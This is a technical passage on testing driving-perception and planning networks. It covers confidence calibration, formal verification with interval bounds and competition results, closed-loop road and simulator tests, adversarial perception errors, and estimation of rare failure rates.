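On average, confidence and correctness differ by 7 percentage points. In this example the detector is overconfident in every group.

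That average can hide a much larger error on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 10 of the 100 reports in the top group are of shop-window dummies, statues and other things the training data lacked, with a few real people among them, and only 2 of the 10 are correct. Of the other 90 reports, 88 (98%) are correct, so the table is unchanged. The detector is then slightly underconfident on familiar objects and severely overconfident on unfamiliar ones, where its mean confidence is 0.96 but only 20% of its reports are correct.

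The way networks calculate confidence helps to explain this. With two classes, a common formula is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the difference between the scores of the two classes. Differences of 2, 4 and 8 give confidences of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. An unfamiliar object that happens to produce a very strong response in a few neurons can make *d* large, and nothing in the formula lowers the confidence because the object is new. In 2019, Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that for a common type of network, confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction if the input moves far enough from the training data. Camera pixels have a limited range, so the proof doesn't say how confident a detector will be about a statue. It does rule out the assumption that confidence always falls when an input is strange.

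In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on data that differed from the training data by increasing amounts, and calibration generally got worse as the difference grew. One popular correction divides the scores by a constant chosen on familiar data, which makes the network less confident on all inputs. It worked well on similar data but not on data that had changed a lot. Averaging several separately trained networks worked best on the changed data, though the five stop-sign detectors in the NIST test show that such networks can still agree on a wrong answer.

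A test report should give the calibration error separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with the number of cases in each group. It should also give the miss rate. An object that the detector never reports has no confidence score and isn't counted in the calibration error, so a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the pedestrians.

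## Proving the absence of a fault for a bounded set of inputs

A detector can pass tests on 50,000 altered copies of a photograph and still fail on the next one. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a network's output stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated set. The set might contain all images that differ from one photograph by at most one brightness level, out of 256, at each pixel. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 brightness values, and each can rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same, so there are about 10³⁸⁷⁰ such images. Nobody could test them all, but a proof can cover them because it works with ranges of values instead of single images.

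*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version of this idea, in which the network must assign the same class to every input in a region around an image. Researchers call a network's proven tolerance of such changes to the image its *certified robustness*. A verification tool either proves the property, finds a *counterexample* (an input in the set that violates it), or runs out of time.

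### Interval bound propagation by hand

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, replaces each input with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

output = *h*₁ − *h*₂

ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the property to prove is that the output stays above −0.3. The method calculates the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

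| Step | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| *h*₂ | 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 | 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7 |
| Output | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |

The method's lower bound on the output is −0.4, so it can't prove the property, even though the property is true. Both hidden values are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) = 1 − 2*x*₂. Its true range is −0.2 to 0.2.

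The error arises because the method treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as unrelated. An output of −0.4 would require *x*₁ to be 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second at the same time. The calculated range can be too wide but never too narrow. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls such a method *sound*, meaning it may raise false alarms but doesn't miss violations.

### Splitting the problem

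*Branch and bound* divides the set into pieces and bounds each piece separately. If every piece satisfies the property, so does the whole set. In the example, halving the range of *x*₁ raises the lower bound from −0.4 to −0.3, which is not quite enough to prove the property. Halving each half gives four pieces, each with a lower bound of −0.25, which proves it.

The choice of what to split matters. If the tool had halved the range of *x*₂ instead, the piece from 0.5 to 0.6 would still have had a lower bound of −0.4. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving the ranges of just 30 of them would produce about a billion pieces.

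Better tools carry formulas as well as ranges through the network. In the example, *x*₁ then cancels out, and the tool finds the exact range without splitting anything. Neurons whose input may be positive or negative are harder to handle, because ReLU has a bend at zero. The tool encloses the bend between straight lines, which can make the computed range wider than the true one. To avoid this, it can split the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. With 30 such neurons there can again be a billion cases, although a good tool discards most of them early.

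No known method is fast on every network. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on detecting objects in sonar images, describes verification as mostly infeasible for full-size detectors such as YOLOX.

### What current tools can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest verification competition, held in July 2026 with thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. The table shows its results on five benchmarks, four of them related to driving. Parameters are the weights and other numbers that a network learns.

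| Task | Size | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Detecting objects, simplified YOLO | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Detecting traffic signs, with only two numbers allowed to vary | About 100,000 parameters | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Adaptive cruise control | One network | 50 | 34 | 16 |
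| Classifying everyday photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Network size is a poor predictor of whether a proof will succeed. VGG-16 is by far the largest of these networks, but in some of its cases only one pixel can change.

The 45 traffic-sign cases come from only nine photographs, each used with five limits on how far a pixel may change (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15). Only 27 cases allow changes of 5 or more, so at least nine of the 36 counterexamples involve changes of 3 or less. Two of the three networks in this benchmark classify more than 95% of ordinary German test images correctly, but that accuracy is weak evidence of how they behave after such small changes.

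These networks are also unusually hard to verify because they round many internal values to −1 or +1. If a tool can't determine the sign of a value, it has to allow for both extremes. The YOLO network was trained on images with adversarial changes, which probably explains part of its much better result. Branch and bound explains another part, since a deliberately simple tool that calculates bounds without splitting proved only 8 of the 72 YOLO cases.

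The YOLO property is also fairly weak. It holds if the network still outputs at least one box for the original object with enough confidence, so it doesn't rule out ghost objects. *VerifIoU* (2024) carries ranges through the calculation of intersection over union, so that a proof can also cover the position of the box. If the lowest value in the resulting range is 0.6, for example, the box counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.5 for every image in the set.

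Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list six such networks for small everyday images. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove that the class won't change. The table shows three of the networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
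|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The wide network is more accurate on ordinary images but harder to verify. Making a network tolerate changes of eight levels greatly reduces its accuracy, and even changes of that size are far smaller than the difference between day and night.

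For larger networks, sampling can provide a weaker guarantee. *COMMIT* (2024) applies sampling to detectors that combine several sensors. The program runs the detector many times with random noise, takes the median box, and calculates a lower bound on its intersection over union that holds with a chosen confidence. The guarantee applies to the median box, so the car would also have to run its detector many times on each scene.

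### Errors in the proofs

Verification tools have bugs too. In the competition, a tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one. Even so, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

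A false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported a proof in all 200 cases involving small vision transformers, a type of network common in newer perception systems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full credit because no one found a counterexample, but ten of its results on other benchmarks were incorrect. Its 77 extra proofs need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

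Rounding can also make a tool's answer unreliable. On the 50 cruise-control cases, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so at least one case received both a proof and a counterexample. The rules accept a counterexample that misses the limit by up to 0.0001, which probably explains the conflict. A car's computer may also round numbers differently from the version of the network in the proof. A team should therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than it needs and check important proofs with a second tool. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

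### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove. Serrano, Sylla and Warren argue in *Generate and Verify* (2020) that no one can formally define what it means for a classifier to recognise pedestrians correctly. Most proofs avoid this problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled and showing that the classifier still gives that label when the image changes slightly.

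Such a proof covers very little of what the car will encounter. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, the pixels along her outline may change by 100 levels or more, which is far outside a limit of two levels. An image of a different pedestrian is even farther outside it. A team can prove the property around each of 3,000 photographs, but it still has to treat the photographs as a sample to conclude anything about other pedestrians.

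Raising the limit doesn't help. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a set wide enough to include a night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could take. A network may fail on some of those, and such a failure prevents a proof without showing how the network performs at night.

The usual solution is to vary a physical quantity, such as the camera's position or the density of fog, instead of each pixel separately. The set then contains only images that these changes can produce, and the tool handles one or two unknowns instead of thousands. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a method that varies a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle. Because these two values determine the right answer, the method also proves that the network's answer is correct within a tolerance, not just that it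 stays the same.

### Moving the camera

For a flat object such as a traffic sign, geometry determines how the picture changes when the camera moves. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use that geometry to calculate each pixel's brightness as a function of the camera's position or angle. They enclose this curve between straight lines, which a verification tool can process.

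Guaranteeing that the lines enclose the whole curve requires a limit on how fast the brightness can change. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 at an angle of 1° and can't change by more than 0.4 per degree, its brightness at 1.1° must lie between 0.46 and 0.54. The program checks enough angles to rule out a larger deviation between them.

Durand and colleagues tried to prove the absence of a fault in networks from the competition, using 100 traffic-sign images with rotations of up to 5° and movements of up to 1 metre. They proved no cases, and 178 attempts ran out of time. Movements of this size are not extreme, since a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, they proved the absence of a fault for 16% of images with camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and for 1% with rotations of up to 1°.

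The network may still be correct in an unproved case, because the straight lines also enclose pixel values that no camera angle produces. This slack grows with the angle. For handwritten digits, the share of proved cases fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. Splitting the range of angles would reduce the slack but take longer. The method also assumes that nothing blocks the view, and for most movements it needs a flat object, so it suits signs and road markings better than people.

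### Fog and light on a whole road

Ghalan and colleagues verified four small end-to-end models that steer a simulated car at 20 miles per hour. The models have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. For both a highway and an arterial road, the team trained one model only in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

At each of many points along the road, they rendered a clear image and one in, say, fog, from the same camera position. They then blended the two:

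image = clear image + *s* × (foggy image − clear image)

The number *s* runs from 0 for clear to 1 for full fog. The tool splits this range into 16 pieces and bounds how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. The team averages the deviation along the road and compares it with a tolerance of 0.84°, the steering error that would bring the car to the edge of its lane if it lasted 1.85 seconds. The calculation takes a few minutes for one model and condition.

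| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

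In all five combinations of model and condition with a proof, the car stayed in its lane in the simulator. The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the 1.85 seconds by observing when cars left the lane on that road. The two disagreements on the arterial road arose because the proof allows the fog or darkness to vary from point to point, and the tool found combinations that exceed the tolerance, while each test drive used the same strength throughout. In the one arterial-road case with a proof, the car used all 2.19 feet of room in its lane, leaving no margin.

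Ghalan and colleagues also report worst cases that fall between the conditions they drove in. For the arterial model trained only in clear conditions, the deviation in low sun was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. The value at 0.60 can't explain why the car left its lane, although they say it does, because the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated deviation was well within the tolerance. Averaging the deviation over the whole road may have hidden a large error on one bend. Nobody has yet driven the model at the intermediate strength.

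A blend also differs from real thin fog. Suppose full fog leaves 5% of an object's contrast at 150 metres. Blending the foggy image equally with the clear one leaves about 52%, whereas real fog of half the density leaves 22%. A proof that covers only blends can therefore miss a model's errors on distant objects in thin fog. Rain is even harder to handle, and the team left it out because the simulator draws it partly at random.

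### Proofs that depend on an image generator

If neither geometry nor a pair of rendered images describes the change, a second network can learn to produce the images. Serrano and colleagues trained one to draw a lane marker from the car's distance and angle to it. They then tried to verify a network that uses the drawing to estimate the distance. They divided the combinations of distance and angle into 400 cells and proved that the estimate was within 25 centimetres of the true distance in 218 of them, or 55%. They found a counterexample in each of another 56 cells, and the remaining 126 were undecided.

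This took 208 hours for images of only 16 by 16 pixels. With 20 steps for each number, there are 400 cells for two numbers and 3.2 million for five. Checking 3.2 million cells at the same speed would take about 190 years. Current tools are much faster, but every additional number still multiplies the work. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a generator that learns its own compact description of the images, but still calls scalable verification of such controllers an open challenge.

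The proof also holds only for images that the generator can produce. A few numbers can describe a lane marker, but a proof about a pedestrian detector would need a generator that covers posture, clothing, lighting and everything that might hide part of the body. If that generator has never learned to produce images of people in wheelchairs, the proof would not cover wheelchair users.

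## Checking whether a model fault becomes a driving failure

Serrano and colleagues could prove that a distance estimate was within 25 centimetres of the truth, but they could not tell from this whether an error of that size would cause a driving failure. That depends on how long the error lasts, how the planner responds to it and where the car is at the time. To find out, testers need a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road.

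### Why errors and crashes don't match up

Suppose two networks each steer a car at 20 km/h, and each points its car 1° off the correct heading on average. One always errs to the left, so after ten seconds its car is about a metre off course. The other errs left and right in alternate frames, so its car stays close to its line. A test on recordings gives both networks the same average error. It also can't show the first car drifting, because each recorded frame shows the road from the human driver's position, not from where the network's steering would have put the car.

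In a car with separate modules, whether a missed detection causes a driving failure also depends on the planner. The planner can cope when the detector misses a car that is pulling away, but missing a car that has stopped ahead may cause a crash. A planner can also fail even when it knows where everything is, as PlanT 2.0 did in the Fail2Drive tests. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true positions of all objects in the cameras' view and let them drive for 16 seconds at a time. One succeeded in 89.7% of these drives and the other in 56.8%. Better detections helped the stronger planner, mainly by preventing collisions, but the weaker planner itself needs fixing.

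A tester can find out which missed objects would matter by adding imaginary ones. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does this on a grid around the car and counts a cell as sensitive if an object there would move the planned path by more than half a metre over the next four seconds. The system then re-examines only the parts of the image that cover sensitive cells, on average 17.8% of the pixels. In 97.2% of 12,146 scenes, the resulting path was within half a metre of the reference path. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead weights each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision. Both methods help rank failures from recordings, but a recording can't show whether the planner would have recovered a moment later.

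### 72 perturbations on one street

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026) is the most direct comparison of recordings with real driving. The researchers applied 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations to recordings, then on the car's own computers, and finally while a Volkswagen Passat drove itself along a public street.

The camera network resembles DAVE-2, the steering network in the DeepXplore tests, and was trained on 150 drives along the same street. For the test on recordings, the team altered the 3,840 images of a 128-second drive and compared the network's steering on the altered images with its steering on the originals.

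They then replayed recordings on the car's hardware to see whether the program could alter each image within 33 milliseconds, the time available between frames. Five camera perturbations, including fog and falling rain, took too long, so the road results don't cover them.

On the road, the team tested each perturbation at the highest of five severity levels first and tried the next level down if the car failed. The table shows six of the results. The errors are square roots of the published mean squared errors, averaged over the five levels and converted to degrees of steering wheel rotation.

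| Perturbation | Typical steering error on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 93° | Completed at level 1, too unstable to start at levels 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 65° | Completed at level 2, turned too little at levels 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 51° | Completed at level 5 |
| Histogram equalization (evened-out brightness) | 46° | Completed at level 5, with jerky steering |
| Blur, as through frosted glass | 27° | Completed at level 2, turned too much at levels 3 to 5 |
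| High-pass filter | 18° | Completed at level 4, collision at level 5 |

A high-pass filter keeps edges and removes smooth shading. On recordings, it had one of the smaller effects, and the error was almost the same at every level. Levels 4 and 5 were no exception, yet at level 5 the car hit an obstacle after completing 96% of the route. Raindrops caused almost three times as much error on recordings, but the car completed the route even at the highest raindrop level.

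Most of the perturbations with the largest errors on recordings also caused failures on the road. A large error is therefore a good warning, but a small one doesn't show that a perturbation is safe. Across all the camera settings the team could compare, the rank correlation between the error on recordings and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

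None of the five settings with the largest errors on recordings was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. This is limited evidence because each setting had only one run, and the dozens that failed tie for the highest failure rate. One run is also too few to tell how much of the high-pass collision was bad luck.

Failures clustered at certain points on the street. In the middle of the route, many perturbations made the car turn too much or too little, and in some runs it began to recover after a bend but still drifted into the parked cars. The same steering error might do no harm on a straight, empty stretch of road. The car also drove poorly in some of the runs it completed. With the frosted-glass blur at level 2, it steered smoothly but averaged 1.29 metres from its normal line.

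### Retraining, and a test in real weather

The team also trained a new version of the camera network on the original images plus one altered copy of each. Each version then drove the full 450 metres three times in normal conditions and three times in each of four real adverse conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops.

| Condition | Original network, routes completed | Retrained network, routes completed |
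|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The gap of 12 to 1 in the difficult conditions is too large to be chance, and the retrained network also stayed closer to its normal line in ordinary weather. But 12 successes are a small sample, and by the 3/*n* rule the true failure rate could still be as high as about 25%. The original network also had no extra training on unaltered images, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the altered images and how much from more training.

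The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity but failed all three times with real ones. The artificial drops may have been too mild or placed differently from real drops. The route also differed, since the earlier camera runs skipped the first 70 metres and included only two of the street's three curves. A team that relied on the artificial test would have passed a network that couldn't complete the street with water on the glass.

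All of these tests used one car on one street, at 20 km/h. The street has no junctions or pedestrian crossings, and the network was trained on it, although in a different season. The failure rates therefore don't apply to other roads, but the mismatch between results on recordings and in actual driving probably does, because it arose even under these simple conditions.

### When detections come and go

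For the lidar tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues used Autoware Mini, open-source driving software that detects obstacles by geometry rather than with a neural network. It removes the ground points, groups the remaining points that lie close together and draws a box around each group. These runs show how a planner reacts when detections go missing, but they are not evidence about faults in a learned lidar detector.

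The share of detections that survived a perturbation predicted poorly whether the car would fail. Randomly thinning out the lidar points removed at most about a third of the detections, and the car still completed the route at the highest level of thinning. Adding scattered false readings removed at most about 5%, but the car failed at all three levels. Across all comparable settings, the rank correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. Errors in the position of the bounding boxes were not significantly related to failures.

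Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's detections and then reappeared during the drives. In runs that the car completed, the system detected on average at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 metres, but this figure doesn't show how the gaps were spread over time. If a lane appears free, then blocked by a parked car, then free again, the planner may keep changing its path and never settle on a way round. A neural network whose detections flicker could cause the same problem.

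### How well do scores on recordings predict driving?

Earlier studies compared the two kinds of test in simulators. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that whenever the two tests disagreed about a steering network, the test on recordings gave the more favorable result, because it missed errors that built up over time. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) found that large errors on recordings always led to serious violations in the simulator. The raindrops on the Passat are an exception, so a large error doesn't prove the car will fail.

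For end-to-end models, how well a test on recordings predicts driving depends largely on the score used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for models with both Bench2Drive simulator scores and scores on recordings. The traditional score on recordings is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. If it predicted driving perfectly, its rank correlation with the driving score would be −1, since a smaller distance should mean better driving. The paper reports −0.36 for seven models, although the figures in its table give −0.14. Neither value differs significantly from zero.

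The NAVSIM benchmark scores a planned path on recordings by its likely consequences:

score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Each term is between 0 and 1. A collision that is the car's fault makes the whole score zero. Across eight models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score.

Some models still ranked differently in the simulator than on NAVSIM. SafeDrive came third of the eight on NAVSIM and had the best collision score, but it came fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, because Bench2Drive penalizes cars that are slow or run out of time. If so, the lower rank doesn't mean that SafeDrive crashed more. NAVSIM's progress term predicted the driving score best (0.83). Its collision term predicted it less well (0.45), partly because all eight models had nearly perfect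 collision scores. A team that mainly cares about collisions should compare models on collisions rather than on overall driving scores.

Closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), which examines Bench2Drive's scoring, cites evidence that some models learn to steer towards the route points the test supplies, so a good score may partly reflect those points. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that results also depend on the simulator's physics, chance, and the controller that turns a path into steering and braking. It recommends reporting at least one score from recordings and one from a simulator with traffic that reacts.

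### Perception errors that score well and cause a crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for sets of detections that earn a high score but still make a planner crash. They used the nuScenes detection score, which combines mean average precision with errors in the position, size and direction of the bounding boxes.

The search starts with large errors and makes them smaller. It first hides one car from the planner for a whole simulated drive. If the planner crashes, it repeatedly halves the time the car is hidden to find the shortest gap that still causes a crash. It then replaces some of the remaining missed detections with slightly misplaced ones, and keeps a change only if the score rises and the planner still crashes.

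| Scenario | Missed detections after the first stage | Missed detections at the end | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 148 of 475 | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 67 of 682 | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 63 of 341 | 22 of 728 | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 70 of 817 | 27 of 627 | 0.97 |
| Turning left | 48 of 378 | 1 of 390 | 0.98 |

On the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to cause a driving failure. Most of the final scores were higher than 99% of the scores a leading detector earned on real recordings. In some cases the errors shifted a car's position a little further in each frame, which misled the tracker about the car's movement. Following a car was much harder to disrupt, and the search had to hide about a third of the detections.

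The errors that caused these crashes are rare combinations. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had adjusted the system until it survived 100 sets of typical detector errors in every scenario. When they made small random changes to the harmful errors, most of the crashes soon disappeared. But because such errors exist, no pass mark below about 0.98 on this score can rule out a crash with that planner.

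*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary kinds of error instead of searching for the worst. In each simulation, a car had to find a gap in a stream of five vehicles at a junction without traffic lights. There were 8,695 runs with normal sensor errors and 9,661 with a false perception added. Without a false perception, the odds of a collision were about 1 in 80. The table shows how much each kind of false perception multiplied those odds.

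| False perception | Odds of a collision multiplied by |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 |
| A blind region 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 |
| All vehicles rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| A vehicle that isn't there | 2.2 |
| A delay of 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 |
| All distances wrong by the same factor | 1.5 (not significant) |

A ghost vehicle more than doubled the odds, so false detections can affect more than comfort. All these figures understate the effect of an error when it is present, because the team switched errors on with a probability of only 1% to 50%, either in each cycle or once for the whole run. Many of the 9,661 runs therefore contained few errors or none. The ranking of the errors is more informative than the sizes of their effects, and it applies to one junction and one simple planner that chooses gaps in traffic.

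### From missed objects to collisions per hour

A rough calculation can connect a perception network's error rate to the vehicle's. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, multiply two numbers:

collisions per hour = serious misses per hour × share of driving time in which a miss would cause a collision

They estimated the second number from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was braking or if the following car could reach it within five seconds.

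| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 19.9%, so about one serious miss in five would lead to a collision. Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on German motorways have one accident with severe or fatal injuries in 130,000 hours. If a developer wants no more than one such collision in a million hours, the limit is about one serious miss in 200,000 hours (0.000001 / 0.199 ≈ 0.000005 per hour).

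The calculation can also go in the other direction, from a detector's measured misses to a collision rate. A research detector that used only lidar made 3 serious misses in 1.4 hours of recordings, which together lasted 17 frames. Oboril and colleagues count every frame as a miss, which gives 12.1 misses per hour and a collision about every 25 minutes. Counting each miss once gives 2.1 per hour and a collision every 2.3 hours. The two estimates differ almost sixfold, though the detector is far from good enough by either one.

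Neither count includes how long a miss lasts. A car can usually still brake after missing an obstacle for a fifth of a second, but may not be able to after missing it for two seconds. The formula also assumes that misses and dangerous situations are independent. Thick fog can make a detector fail at the same moment as it makes the cars ahead brake, so the true collision rate could be higher than the formula predicts. The formula is useful for setting a first limit, but a closed-loop test has to replace its assumptions.

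### Estimating a rare failure rate

If a car fails in 1 of 10,000 simulated drives, ordinary random sampling is expensive. The number of runs needed for a given relative error is about

runs = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × error²)

where *p* is the failure probability. For *p* = 1/10,000 and an error of 10%, this is a million runs.

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* reaches rare failures in stages. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random traffic scenes and records how close each came to a collision, measured by the shortest time to collision. In the most dangerous tenth, it is below 4 seconds. The program discards the other 900 scenes and replaces them with slightly changed copies of the dangerous 100. It accepts only copies that also stay below 4 seconds, and it favours those that are likely in real traffic. In the most dangerous tenth of the new set, the time might be below 2 seconds. If two more stages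 reach 1 second and then 0.1 seconds, the probability of getting below 0.1 seconds is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

This takes a few thousand runs. The same number of ordinary random runs would most likely contain no failure at all.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used the method on openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, which people install in their own cars. In each run, openpilot drove for up to ten seconds on a motorway with five other cars in the CARLA simulator. The program varied the weather and the other cars' positions, speeds and behaviour. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the failures include some very near misses.

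About 1 run in 10,000 failed. Each run covers 200 metres at around 20 metres per second, so this is about one failure per 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles). Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with the same number of random runs. When the team trained a generator on the failures and drew further scenes from it, they matched the precision of random sampling with about a hundredth as many runs. Random sampling did better than splitting for events more common than 1 in 1,000, so splitting is worthwhile only for rare failures.

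The failures fell into four groups, each combining either low sun or rain with either a small or a large speed difference between the cars. In one crash, sunlight on the camera kept openpilot from detecting a blue car ahead, and in another, rain made it misjudge the lane boundaries. Failures in rain were about twice as likely as those in sun.

One of the crashes in sunlight would have been hard to find by testing the components separately. When the sun blinded the camera, the perception network correctly gave a very high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but its best estimate of that position also moved forward, away from openpilot. The planner used the best estimate, made too little allowance for the uncertainty and accelerated into the other car. A test of the network could have counted the high uncertainty as correct behaviour, and a test of the planner could have shown a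 safe path for the position it received. The planner could be repaired to keep a greater distance when the position is uncertain.

The rate of 1 in 1,250 miles is different from openpilot's accident rate because the simulator had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used at the time, and no human driver who could take over. The rate also depends on the team's model of traffic and weather. If low sun is twice as common in that model as it really is, failures in low sun will be overstated by the same factor. The software has also changed since 2019.

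Newer work applies such searches to commercial systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of an autonomous truck from Torc Robotics as another vehicle cut in front of the truck. They added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position, typically about 2 metres along the road when that vehicle was 50 metres away. In 2,000 random runs, the truck never crashed.

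Two search methods did find crashes. A program trained by reinforcement learning to choose harmful errors caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly always in the same way. A method based on a diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from errors that were more likely to occur. In five of the nine, the truck could still have stopped in time, so Warner and colleagues attribute those collisions to the planner.

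As with other searches for failures, neither 94.6% nor nine in 300 is a failure rate. To turn such results into a probability, the tester has to give each failure a weight:

weight = probability under the traffic or sensor model / probability under the search

If the search produces a certain sequence of errors 1,000 times as often as the sensor model would, a crash with that sequence gets a weight of 1/1,000. The sum of the crashes' weights divided by the total number of runs estimates the failure probability. Warner and colleagues didn't calculate this estimate. Their 2,000 random runs only put the probability below about 0.15%. That limit applies only to errors of the size they assumed, which they chose as an upper limit instead of measuring a real sensor.

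The weights become unreliable when the search hardly ever produces some kinds of failure. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in models that choose their actions partly at random. They adjust a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while keeping it close enough to the original for the weights to stay stable. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion. The method is general, and it may be useful for the end-to-end driving models that choose paths partly at random. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, practitioners report that they already use splitting and similar methods, and they name the large number of variables in a traffic scene as the main obstacle.

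### Cheap and detailed simulators

All these estimates depend on the simulator. A detailed simulator calculates the car's physics and its camera images or lidar points, which can take minutes per scene. A faster one uses simple formulas for the car's motion and gives the planner the true positions of all objects. It can't reveal a fault in the perception network because it never runs that network.

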